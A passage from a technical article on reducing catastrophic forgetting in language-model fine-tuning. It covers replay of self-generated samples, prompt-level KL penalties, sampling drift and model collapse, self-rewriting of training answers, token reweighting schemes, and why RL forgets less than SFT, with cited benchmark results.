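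Shi and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they applied KL along the new task's answers. At each position, the new data trained the model towards one token while the KL term pulled it towards the original model's prediction. Forgetting fell only from 28.1 to 20.6 points. The answers were also short, so the KL covered only about a tenth as many tokens as in prompted replay, which may partly explain the poor result.

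Li and Hoiem's *Learning without Forgetting* could use new-task images to preserve old behaviour because its image classifiers had separate outputs for the old and new labels. The network could learn a new label for a photograph while keeping its earlier probabilities for the old labels. A language model, however, uses the same outputs for old and new answers.

### Preserving predictions on the input text

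The new task's prompts are still useful if the preservation loss applies to the prompts themselves. SFT usually masks them, so the new data set no target for those tokens and nothing contradicts the original model's predictions there. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfAug*, run both models over each prompt and add a KL penalty at every prompt token:

total loss = next-token loss on the answer + α × KL on the prompt

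This method needs no generated text. It constrains the chain-rule formula's prompt term, which prompted replay drops, although it uses reverse KL from the original model and real prompts from the new task. A chat model rarely has to predict a user's message, so constraining those predictions can improve its answers only through the weights used for both.

The authors developed SelfAug for models that answer questions using retrieved documents, where a prompt can run to thousands of tokens. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA on CRAG, a set of such questions that gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for no answer and −1 for a wrong one. With α = 0.5, the results were as follows, with the CRAG score as a percentage:

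| Training | CRAG | IFEval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | −13.1 | 71.9 |
| LoRA | 8.8 | 48.8 |
| LoRA with Magpie replay | 6.2 | 58.0 |
| LoRA with SelfAug | 10.9 | 62.1 |

SelfAug prevented a little over half of the drop on IFEval and slightly improved the new skill. It also helped models from 3 to 72 billion parameters, though the largest still fell from 83.7 to 62.9 on IFEval. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned on the same data, SelfAug's advantage over Magpie replay shrank to 0.4 points on IFEval (72.1 against 71.7). The reported scores are the best of five runs, so a gap that small is weak evidence of a real difference.

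The penalty covers many tokens when prompts are long, but it would cover very few in a task with one-line prompts. Long prompts also seem to make the penalty more necessary. As the average input grew from 2,000 to 8,000 tokens, the IFEval score after plain LoRA fell from 58.2 to 50.3. SelfAug raised these scores to 63.0 and 57.7.

### Matching the samples to the behaviour

Unconditional samples work well for preserving knowledge and the ability to continue articles or programs, especially when the trainer can't list everything worth keeping. The original model's answers to a broad set of general prompts are better for preserving how a chat model responds, including length, format and instruction following. If no suitable collection of prompts is available, prompts written from templates are a reasonable substitute. The prompts need to ask for something specific, because Kwon and Zou found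 that chat models often respond to vague openings with a short question about what the user wants.

To sample refusals, tool calls or less common languages, developers need to write prompts for them or use a system prompt that steers the model towards them. If the behaviour depends on a setting, the samples should cover each setting. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built on Nemotron 3 Super, which can answer with or without written reasoning. To preserve both modes, Jupiter-N's developers had Nemotron answer UltraChat prompts in each.

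Length limits can also leave a behaviour unprotected. Shi and colleagues turned off written reasoning and stopped each answer at 512 tokens, a limit that between 34% and 41% of the answers reached. Samples of that length show how an answer begins, but a model that reasons for thousands of tokens needs samples long enough to include the checking, the conclusion and the point where the model stops.

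## How training on its own outputs can change a model

Using text sampled from the original model as replay data can change the model, even though next-token loss on that text has an average gradient of zero at the original weights. A real dataset is a finite sample, the sampling settings may distort the model's probabilities, and trainers often discard some samples.

### Drift from finite samples

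Suppose a model refuses 10% of borderline requests. A batch of 64 of its answers to such requests will contain 6.4 refusals on average, with a standard deviation of 2.4. One batch may therefore contain four refusals and the next nine. Training on the first batch makes refusals slightly rarer, and training on the second makes them slightly more common.

If the original model wrote all the batches, the average gradient pulls the refusal rate back towards 10% once it has moved. If each batch comes from the model as it currently is, nothing pulls the rate back, so it follows a random walk, and its typical distance from 10% grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. A fixed replay set also has sampling error. Among 1,000 answers, the share of refusals will typically be between 9% and 11%, and further passes over the set train the model towards that share.

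*On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on its own answers, sampled at temperature 1 using prompts from the public instruction dataset Tulu 3. Any practical learning rate lowered the model's score on IFEval. When the learning rate fell steadily to zero, the score eventually stopped dropping but did not recover. The researchers suggest that chance differences between batches move the model away from the version that wrote the data, so the data become off-policy and the errors build up.

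The pull back towards the original model should limit this drift, but it is weak while the model is close to the original. Adam, the usual optimiser, may also add to the drift. It divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent typical size, so its steps do not shrink just because the average gradient is near zero. With the common momentum setting of 0.9, gradients that are pure noise still move each weight by about 23% of the learning rate per step.

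This drift is usually a smaller problem than the forgetting that replay prevents. When Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on company documents alone, its IFEval score fell from 85% to 45%. When 30% of the training data was the model's own answers to chat prompts, the score fell only to 79%. But no proportion of these answers, including 100%, kept the score at 85%.

In another experiment, training a model on its own samples changed it little. Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, used LoRA to fine-tune a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own solutions to a set of coding problems, with five independent solutions per problem. Its *pass@100*, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts is correct, changed by +0.7, +1.8 and −3.4 points on three benchmarks. They used the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out samples, which would have helped to limit drift.

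Fithian and colleagues also showed the model its earlier attempts and had it write a different solution each time. They then removed the earlier attempts from the prompts and trained on the solutions as before. The result was very different from training on independent solutions, with pass@100 rising by 10.8 to 12.5 points and single-attempt accuracy falling by 1.7 to 6.4 points. The model wrote all the data in both cases, but only the independent solutions came from its usual distribution.

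### Temperature and truncation

Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one:

q(token) = p(token)^(1/T) / sum of p^(1/T) over all tokens

If three possible tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 squares them to 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01. Dividing by their sum, 0.54, gives about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. A model that fits these samples perfectly will have those probabilities at temperature 1. If the trainer samples from this new model at 0.5 and trains again, the probabilities become still more uneven:

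| Model | First token | Second token | Third token | Entropy (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.80 |
| After one round | 0.907 | 0.074 | 0.019 | 0.35 |
| After two rounds | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.0004 | 0.04 |

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, and it is zero when one token is certain. Two rounds of training on outputs sampled at temperature 0.5 have the same effect as one round at 0.25, because the temperatures multiply.

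Users can unintentionally sharpen the model's output distribution again. The recommended settings for Qwen3-4B-Instruct include a temperature of 0.7. If a trainer generates replay data at 0.7 and users then run the fine-tuned model at 0.7, the effective temperature could be as low as 0.49 (0.7 × 0.7).

The effect of truncation can also compound over repeated rounds of training. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10, sampling with a top-p of 0.8 keeps the first two and rescales them to 0.83 and 0.17. If the model learns these probabilities, the first token alone exceeds the threshold in the second round, so the sampler drops the second token.

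Real training rarely fits the samples this closely, and replay is only part of the data. This may be why temperatures from 0.6 to 1.2 made no clear difference in Bansal and Sanghavi's single round of fine-tuning. Raising the temperature above 1 also changes the distribution, by flattening it. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) points out that samples at any temperature other than 1 are off-policy.

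### Sharpening a model on purpose

Some researchers use this effect to improve a model. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had six models each write one solution per problem for about 10,000 programming problems. They then fine-tuned each model on its own solutions, removing only empty answers and one-line stubs and not checking whether the programs worked. Qwen3-30B-Instruct's accuracy on LiveCodeBench v6 rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. The other five models gained 2.1 to 7.5 points.

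For the four Qwen models, the sampling temperature was above 1, so the sharpening came from truncation. Zhang and colleagues explain the improvement by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At some positions only one token is right, and truncation removes the unlikely alternatives, which are mostly errors. At others, such as the start of a function, several approaches could work. Truncation keeps the leading candidates there, and the high temperature makes their probabilities more even.

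A small simulation with a 16-token vocabulary illustrated this. When only one token was right, training raised its probability from 75% to 94.8% and left one alternative. Five tokens remained when several were plausible.

Adjusting the sampling temperature of the original Qwen3-30B-Instruct did not produce the same improvement. Its accuracy stayed between 41.3% and 43.5% at every temperature tested. The training solutions did not have to be good. At temperature 2 with no truncation, about 62% of the outputs contained no usable code, but training on them raised accuracy to 48.1%, provided that truncation was on when the model was tested.

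The same training damaged some other abilities in the smaller models. Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 47.5% to 31.7% on writing shell commands and from 61.3% to 55.0% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 4.7% to 0.3% on AIME, often because it gave a block of code instead of a number. The two 30-billion-parameter models stayed within about two points of their original scores on every test. The training prompts were all about programming, and this narrow focus may have caused some of the losses. Still, the results show that training a model on its own outputs does not guarantee that it keeps its earlier abilities.

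### What filtering removes

Keeping only the model's correct or well-formed answers changes the training target to the model's original distribution restricted to answers that pass the filter. If a fraction a of the answers to a prompt passes, KL(filtered ‖ original) for that prompt is −ln a. This divergence is 0.05 nats if the filter keeps 95% of answers, 0.51 if it keeps 60%, and 2.30 if it keeps 10%.

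Filtering for correctness also selects for anything that tends to accompany a correct answer. Suppose half of a model's solutions are short, and 80% of the short solutions are correct but only 40% of the long ones. After filtering, two-thirds of the solutions are short. The mix of prompts changes too. If the trainer keeps every correct answer, a problem the model solves 90% of the time contributes nine times as many examples as one it solves 10% of the time, and problems it never solves contribute none.

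Format filters can remove refusals, since a refusal may not contain the required number or code block. Length limits can likewise remove long answers. In Shi and colleagues' replay data, more than a third of the answers reached the 512-token limit, so discarding those would have left only the shorter ones.

Filtering can still help if the aim is to improve the model. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) found that training on a model's raw solutions could lower performance, while training only on solutions that passed the model's own checks improved it in several domains. But filtering Fithian and colleagues' varied solutions for correctness made relatively little difference to the results.

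A model can have high average accuracy even when its answers have become less varied. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) studied models trained with their own correct answers as demonstrations. Their average accuracy was high, but extra attempts often added little because the models kept trying much the same thing.

### Repeating the process over generations

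When each model trains only on samples from the previous one, rare behaviours can disappear by chance. Suppose a behaviour appears in one of every 1,000 answers, and each generation trains on 1,000 samples. The first set has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. If each model copies the frequencies in its data exactly, a behaviour missing from one set can never return. After ten generations, the behaviour has about an 84% chance of having disappeared. If it survives, it will be on average about six times as common as at first.

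Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues made this problem widely known as *model collapse* in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement dataset of the same size, and trained the next generation on that. Over the generations, perplexity on real text (the exponential of the next-token loss) rose from about 20 to 28, which is an increase in loss of about 0.34 nats per token. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation, performance degraded only slightly.

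By the ninth generation, one continuation of a passage about church architecture had become a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalising repetition during generation did not help, because it pushed the models towards less probable continuations, and perplexity doubled compared with the original. The experiment used beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, so sharpening may have caused some of the damage.

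Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, showed that the harm from training on synthetic data depends largely on whether the old data is discarded. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on children's stories, starting a new model from scratch in each generation. When each synthetic dataset replaced the previous data, the loss on held-out stories kept rising, and it rose faster at a sampling temperature of 0.3 than at 1. When they added each synthetic dataset to all the earlier data, the loss stayed level or fell. The larger dataset alone did not explain this, because models trained on equally large sets of purely synthetic text still got worse, though more slowly.

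They also proved a version of this result for linear regression. If new data replace old data, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate, the error added by generation i shrinks as 1/i², so the total stays below π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first generation's error.

Accumulating data limits the damage but does not always eliminate it. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment with image models, error still rose slowly. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) proves that, in the models it analyses, mixing in real data does not generally remove the harm unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. The disagreement is partly over definitions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether error keeps growing, while *Strong Model Collapse* compares a mixture with the same amount of purely real data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues found eight definitions of collapse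 in 28 papers (*Position*, 2025). They argue that the most catastrophic forecasts rest on unrealistic assumptions, but that the loss of rare cases is a real risk.

In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment on children's stories, keeping the first dataset protected the later models even though GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written it. A trainer who fine-tunes the same model repeatedly, without access to its original training data, can therefore keep the first replay set and add samples for newly learned tasks. Replacing the whole set with samples from the latest model each time would risk compounding that model's errors.

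### Checks and remedies

Trainers can detect sharpened data before training by running the original model over the samples. At each position, they record the loss on the sampled token and the entropy of the model's full next-token distribution. For samples at temperature 1 without truncation, the average loss and average entropy should be nearly equal. In the example with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.80 nats, but samples at temperature 0.5 have an average loss of only 0.49. Trainers can fix this by sampling again at temperature 1 with top-p set to 1 and top-k off.

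Comparing answer lengths, refusal rates and the mix of prompts before and after filtering helps show what the filter changed. Filtering distorts the data less if it discards only broken text and keeps the same number of answers for each prompt.

Drift appears only during training, so the trainer can measure it without the new task by fine-tuning on the self-generated data alone, with the planned learning rate and number of steps. If scores on old tasks fall, the trainer can lower the learning rate or use more distinct samples instead of repeating the same ones. Replacing next-token loss with KL loss also makes the gradients less noisy.

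After the real run, the original and fine-tuned models should answer the same few hundred prompts with the same settings. Two sets of answers from the original model show how much difference to expect by chance. Several measurements are useful:

- **Length:** Across 60 fine-tuned models, Shi and colleagues found a strong rank correlation between the change in accuracy and the median answer length relative to the original model's.
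- **Repeated phrases:** One simple measure is the share of answers in which the same eight-word phrase occurs at least three times.
- **Diversity:** For tasks with checkable answers, pass@k for larger values of k shows whether extra attempts still help. Fithian and colleagues also compared the structure of correct programs, so that renaming a variable did not count as a new solution.
- **Entropy:** Both models should process the same texts, because otherwise differences in what they wrote will affect the result. A fall in entropy does not always mean less useful variety. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-30B-Instruct became more concentrated on likely tokens, yet its pass@5 rose by 18.1 points, compared with 12.9 for a single attempt.

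## Rewriting the new examples in the model's own words

Replay leaves the new examples as they are. Their answers usually come from people or from another model, so SFT teaches the model an unfamiliar way of writing along with the new content, which is often all the trainer wants. If the original model rephrases each answer before training, most of the wording will already be familiar to it, so training changes the model less.

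### The rewriting method

Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, do this in four steps:

1. Give the original model the question and the existing answer, labelled as a reference, with the instruction "Using the reference answer as a guide, write your own response."
2. Check the result. For a mathematics problem, this means comparing its final answer with the one in the reference.
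3. If the check succeeds, use the rewritten answer. Otherwise, keep the original.
4. Fine-tune on the question and the chosen answer with ordinary next-token loss, leaving the reference out of the prompt.

The reference answer lets the model write good answers to questions it would otherwise get wrong. The fallback in step 3 keeps every example in the dataset, but the answers the model failed to restate stay in a style foreign to it, and these are probably among the hardest.

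One of their examples is a school problem in which Lisa earns half of $60, Tommy earns half as much as Lisa, and the student must work out how much more Lisa earned than Tommy. The original answer gives the arithmetic in three short sentences and ends with "The answer is 15." The rewritten answer does the same arithmetic in longer sentences and ends with "Therefore, the answer is 15."

Suppose the original model, having done the arithmetic, would begin the last sentence with "Therefore" 90% of the time and "The" 2% of the time. As before, a training step changes each token's score in proportion to its target probability minus its current one. One deliberately large step has these effects:

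| Next token | Before training | After a step on the original answer | After a step on the rewritten answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Therefore" | 90% | 74% | 91% |
| "The" | 2% | 11% | 2% |
| Anything else | 8% | 15% | 7% |

The training step on the original answer changes the model a good deal without teaching it anything about Lisa's earnings, while training on the rewritten answer barely changes it at this position.

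### Results on Llama 2

Yang and colleagues ran most of their tests on Llama-2-7b-chat, a 2023 model that is weak by current standards. They fine-tuned it with LoRA on function calls (OpenFunctions), school mathematics (GSM8K) or code (MagiCoder). HumanEval tests coding. The safety columns show how often the model gave a safe response to harmful requests, first as written and then with a suffix meant to stop the model refusing. The last column shows how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model.

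| Training data | Function calls | GSM8K | HumanEval | Safe | Safe with suffix | Preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 19.6 | 29.4 | 13.4 | 99.8 | 88.9 | 66.0 |
| OpenFunctions | 34.8 | 21.5 | 9.8 | 98.3 | 87.3 | 35.5 |
| OpenFunctions, rewritten | 36.6 | 29.1 | 15.2 | 99.2 | 94.4 | 67.7 |
| GSM8K | 17.9 | 31.9 | 12.2 | 82.1 | 54.8 | 23.4 |
| GSM8K, rewritten | 17.9 | 34.4 | 14.6 | 87.1 | 65.6 | 66.7 |
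| MagiCoder | 3.6 | 23.2 | 18.9 | 96.7 | 83.7 | 76.5 |
| MagiCoder, rewritten | 8.0 | 24.9 | 18.3 | 97.9 | 88.7 | 76.1 |

Rewriting did not make the new skill harder to learn. But the small differences on the new tasks are weak evidence of which version teaches better. The function-call scores are consistent with a test of 112 questions, so the gap between 34.8 and 36.6 would be two questions.

Rewriting most clearly benefited general helpfulness, where it completely prevented two large drops. The drop after training on GSM8K may come from the shortening of answers that Shi and colleagues observed, since GSM8K's answers are terse. Safety recovered much less, and after training on GSM8K, rewriting prevented only about a third of the loss on harmful requests with the suffix. Yang and colleagues measured safety by searching for keywords, which is a rough test. The Llama 2 model's scores on general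 knowledge tests hardly changed, whether the answers were original or rewritten.

With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, training on the original function-call data lowered GSM8K from 81.6 to 77.8, and rewriting raised it only to 79.5.

### Why surprising tokens move the model so far

In the example, the push on the target token's score is 0.98 if the target is "The" and 0.10 if it is "Therefore". When the target is "The" and the model gives "Therefore" a 90% probability, the score for "Therefore" also gets a push of −0.90. If the model had spread its probability over hundreds of tokens, each token other than the target would get only a tiny push. So the largest gradients tend to come from tokens that contradict a confident prediction.

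These pushes also last longer. In a choice between two tokens, raising one token's probability from 2% to 50% requires changing the gap between their scores by 3.9. Starting from 0.01%, it requires a change of 9.2, and the push stays close to full strength for most of that change.

### Rephrasing, self-output and masking

If surprising tokens cause the damage, a trainer could simply leave them out of the loss. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, compared this with two ways of generating new answers:

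- Rephrasing follows Yang and colleagues' approach, but discards answers that fail the check.
- For self-output, the original model answers each question up to 32 times without seeing the reference, and the trainer keeps a correct answer with low perplexity.
- Masking keeps the original answers but ignores every token to which the original model gives a probability below 0.4. This removes 20% to 24% of the tokens.

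The table shows accuracy after training Llama 3 8B Instruct with LoRA on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. BIRD tests database queries, and ARC tests science knowledge.

| Training answers | MBPP (new task) | MATH | ARC | GSM8K | BIRD | Preparation (GPU time) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 59.3 | 31.4 | 78.2 | 72.6 | 20.5 | – |
| Original | 57.9 | 23.3 | 59.1 | 18.5 | 17.6 | 0 |
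| Rephrased | 54.1 | 30.0 | 75.4 | 72.4 | 19.2 | 37 minutes |
| Self-output | 61.6 | 33.4 | 79.2 | 78.4 | 20.0 | 17 hours |
| Original, masked | 61.1 | 32.0 | 78.9 | 75.4 | 20.7 | 5 minutes |

All three methods prevented most of the forgetting. Masking a random quarter of the tokens did not, so the benefit depended on which tokens were masked. In the smaller Gemma 2 2B, masking only tokens with a probability below 0.001, about 6% of the total, reduced the average relative drop in performance on other tasks from 38.2% to 2.9%.

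Self-output was more predictable to the model than rephrased text, with an average perplexity on MBPP of 1.16, compared with 1.69 for rephrased answers and 4.83 for the originals. One likely reason is that the model takes some words from the reference when rephrasing, and these become harder to predict in training, where the prompt doesn't include the reference.

Self-output has a different weakness, which is that it keeps fewer problems in the training data. The model produced a correct answer to only 57% of the problems and the rest were dropped, whereas rephrasing kept 87%. Wu and colleagues also trained on self-output that was entirely wrong. MBPP accuracy fell to 56.1%, but scores on other tasks stayed about as high as with correct answers, so familiar wording protected old abilities even when the answers were wrong.

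This experiment is weak evidence that masking preserves learning, because the model learned little with any method. The best method raised the number of test problems solved by only nine out of 378, and masking raised it by seven. A run with a KL penalty raised it by five, although the reported change in the model's weights was zero. The learning rate also explains much of the damage from training on the original answers. Lowering it from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷ cut the average relative loss on other tasks from 34.7% to 1.6%.

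### Reducing the weight of surprising tokens

A token can be surprising because the data use an unfamiliar style or because they contain new information. If an answer names a newly appointed minister, the model may give the name a probability of 0.001. A mask that removes tokens with a probability below 0.4 would then remove the name, which is the one thing the example was meant to teach.

Several methods reduce the weight of such tokens without removing them. DFT multiplies each token's loss by the model's current probability p for that token, so "The" in the example would get a weight of 0.02. TALR uses a power of p instead. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the TALR weight as p^(1/τ), with a minimum of 0.01, where τ is the median across the batch of each answer's average loss. FLOW weights whole examples, giving more weight to those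 on which the original model already has a low loss.

Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* that a low probability alone is not enough to identify a harmful token. They weight each token's loss by the entropy of the model's 20 most probable next tokens, divided by its maximum, ln 20. The weight is close to 0 when the model is confident and close to 1 when it is undecided among many tokens, in which case it learns at nearly full strength. In the example above, treating "anything else" as one token gives an entropy of about 0.38 nats and a weight of about 0.13.

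Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was trained on 19,000 mathematics solutions written by a larger Qwen model. The general score is the average of results on tests of knowledge, instruction following and Chinese pronoun resolution.

| Training | Mathematics | General |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 43.8 | 84.8 |
| SFT | 66.5 | 81.6 |
| SFT with a KL penalty | 53.6 | 80.9 |
| FLOW | 65.4 | 82.4 |
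| DFT | 55.3 | 80.7 |
| TALR | 59.5 | 79.9 |
| Entropy weighting | 65.5 | 83.7 |

Entropy weighting prevented about two-thirds of the loss in general performance and kept nearly all of the gain in mathematics. Models trained with DFT or TALR learned less and forgot more than those trained with SFT. Entropy weighting reduced the general performance loss from 4.6 points to 1.0 in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, but only from 6.0 to 3.9 in a 9-billion-parameter GLM model.

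When Diao and colleagues masked the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, the smaller Qwen model's mathematics score fell from 68.3 before training to 65.6, whereas entropy weighting raised it to 69.3. They acknowledge that their method is unsuitable for correcting outdated facts, because it resists changes to the model's confident predictions, whether right or wrong.

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *InfoSFT*, give the most weight to tokens of middling probability:

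weight = p × [ln(0.93/0.07) − ln(p/(1 − p))], or zero if this is negative

The weight is about 0.13 at p = 0.02, 1.29 at p = 0.5 and 0.35 at p = 0.9, and it reaches zero at p = 0.93, which is roughly the average probability that models assign to the tokens in their own answers. Only the ratios between these weights matter, because the learning rate sets the overall scale.

How much this helps depends on what the model already knows. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-Math-7B on mathematics solutions, and its score on MATH-500 rose from 52.8% to 53.4% with SFT, 65.4% with DFT and 69.7% with InfoSFT. Llama-3.1-8B started much lower, at 3.2%, and improved least with DFT, reaching 15.5%, compared with 24.0% with SFT and 27.8% with InfoSFT.

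In another experiment, both weightings did worse than ordinary SFT because the new behaviour was very unlikely at first. The training answers began with a marker that opens a passage of written reasoning, and the Qwen chat model almost never produced that marker. The model originally scored 43.7% on a set of competition problems. After two epochs, it scored 52.4% with SFT, 47.5% with InfoSFT and 38.1% with DFT. It never learned to use the marker with InfoSFT alone. Ordinary SFT can make an unfamiliar format familiar before the weighting begins. One epoch of SFT followed by one of InfoSFT gave 50.9%, and the best result on a harder competition.

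All of these weights are zero or positive. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) points out that such a weight can shrink or enlarge a token's effect on the model's updates but cannot reverse it, so enough further training may still teach the model an unwanted style.

### Keeping the answer but softening the target

A trainer can also keep the original wording and change the target probabilities. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) runs two copies of the model, a student and a teacher, over each given answer. The student's prompt contains only the question, while the teacher's also contains the complete answer and a request to repeat it. Training lowers the forward KL from the teacher to the student at every token. The teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's. Neither copy generates text, unlike in related methods where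 the model samples answers during training.

Zhu and colleagues measured the effect in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to use tools. They looked at positions where the teacher was not already close to certain of the given token:

| | Probability of the given token | Total for the original model's five favourite alternatives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| Teacher before training | 0.55 | 0.46 |
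| After SFT | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| After training with the teacher | 0.86 | 0.10 |

The teacher's target allows other reasonable words, but the trained model keeps only a little of that flexibility. The effect on forgetting is correspondingly small. Across four models trained on tool use, average scores on general tests were less than one point higher than after SFT. New-task accuracy, averaged over tool use and three sciences, was 0.6 to 1.8 points higher.

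The method could also teach unfamiliar facts. After training on recent news, the small Qwen model's accuracy rose from 1.5% to 38.0%, compared with 36.8% for SFT. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned slightly less than with SFT (45.8% against 48.3%) but also forgot slightly less.

### What can go wrong in the rewriting

A model may distort content it does not understand when rewriting it. When Wu and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B on rephrased MATH solutions, its MATH score fell from 28.1% to 20.0%. They had discarded rewrites with a wrong final answer but had not checked the reasoning, so solutions with faulty reasoning and a correct answer could remain. *RAFT* (2026) adds a step to filter out rewrites that depart from the original meaning, and *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) uses RL to train a separate rewriting agent.

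Open-ended answers have no final result to compare, so errors can get through more easily. One of Yang and colleagues' published rewrites explains how to select part of a list in Python and states that `a[1:3:2]` returns the elements at indices 1, 3 and 5. The expression returns only the element at index 1, because a selection stops before its end position, as the reference had explained. Training on this rewrite would teach the model an error that the original data did not contain.

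The rewriting prompt can also leave traces in the answers. The rewritten answer about Lisa's earnings opens with "Here is the response:", which would be an odd way to answer a user. In another example, the question asks for a function call as a single string, but the rewrite adds a heading and a paragraph of explanation. A trainer can catch many such cases by counting repeated openings and running the format checks that the finished model will have to pass.

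Low perplexity alone does not show that a rewrite is good. Ren, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, compared several ways of generating answers and found that none worked best on every task. On GSM8K, a Mistral model scored 62.7% after training on step-by-step answers and 59.2% after training on direct answers written by Claude, even though the step-by-step answers had higher perplexity. Perplexity ranked the strategies correctly when they measured it with one of the model's own answers in the prompt as an example of its style. They needed only 50 examples per strategy, so a trainer can compare several rewriting prompts before generating a full dataset. Their scores measure only learning, so the trainer still has to test the chosen prompt for forgetting.

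## Training on answers sampled as training proceeds

Rewriting brings the training answers closer to the model's own wording, but the dataset stays the same while the model changes. In RL, the model writes new answers at every training step. Most of the experiments below use GRPO, in which the model writes a group of answers to each prompt and a checker gives each one a reward, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The update makes answers that scored above the group's average more probable and those below it less probable.

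A model often forgets much less when trained with RL than with SFT on answers from people or other models. The leading explanation is that a new task usually has many correct answers, and RL favours the ones the model already gives.

### The nearest way to be right

Suppose a model gives wrong answers to a prompt with a total probability of 0.5, and gives three right answers probabilities of 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. It could become always right by keeping the right answers in proportion, which doubles them to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It could also become always right by giving only the third answer. Both earn full reward, but their distances from the original model differ:

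in proportion: 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.3) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.15) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats

third answer only: 1 × ln(1/0.05) = ln 20 ≈ 3.0 nats

Shenfeld and colleagues prove a lemma that no always-right distribution is closer than the proportional one. Let p be the original distribution and S the set of right answers. For any distribution q that contains only right answers:

KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p restricted to S) − ln p(S)

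The last term is how far filtering alone moves the model, as described earlier, and is the same for every q. The first term is zero only when q keeps the right answers in their original proportions to each other, as filtered samples do. SFT trains the model towards whichever right answers the dataset contains. If they are all like the third answer, the model has to move 3.0 nats.

Shenfeld and colleagues then treat RL as a repeated two-step procedure, which restricts the current model to its right answers and then fits the model to the result. Their theorem states that this converges to the always-right model with the smallest KL(new ‖ original), among those the model can represent. It assumes:

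- a finite set of answers and a reward of 0 or 1;
- an exponential family of models, in which every answer has some probability;
- at least one always-right model in that family;
- fits that are exact, or whose errors add up to a finite total.

They acknowledge that neural networks do not generally form an exponential family. The second and third assumptions also conflict if any possible answer is wrong, because a model that gives every answer some probability will sometimes give a wrong one. The theorem therefore makes sense only as a statement about a limit.

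Real RL also takes small steps instead of completing each fit. If every answer has its own adjustable score, a plain gradient step changes that score in proportion to the answer's reward minus the average reward, multiplied by its probability. In the example, the scores of the three right answers rise in proportion to 0.15, 0.075 and 0.025. The most common one gains fastest, so the proportions among right answers change and the answers become less varied. But even a model that always gave the most common right answer would be only 1.2 nats from the original, so RL can still stay much closer to it than SFT on rare answers.

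The theorem concerns reverse KL from the original model, whereas forward KL better predicted forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' toy task. But if the model still gives wrong answers 1% of the time, keeping the right answers in their original proportions minimises both. In the example, forward KL is then 1.61 nats, compared with 3.23 if the third right answer has a probability of 0.97 and the other two have 0.01 each.

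### Fresh answers or negative examples

RL differs from SFT in two ways that could explain the gap. It trains on the current model's answers, and it usually pushes down wrong answers as well as raising right ones. To separate these, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on chemistry questions with four methods:

| Source of answers | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers |
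| --- | --- | --- |
| Current model | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Outside the model | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce samples answers from the current model and applies SFT to only the correct ones. SimPO trains the model to prefer a correct outside answer to an incorrect one. 1–0 Reinforce behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO behaved much like SFT. At the same accuracy on the new task, the two on-policy methods, 1–0 Reinforce and GRPO, had a smaller KL divergence from the original model and kept more of the old abilities, so negative examples don't seem to be the reason RL forgets less. However, GPT-4o wrote the outside answers, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from fresh answers and how much from the model's own wording.

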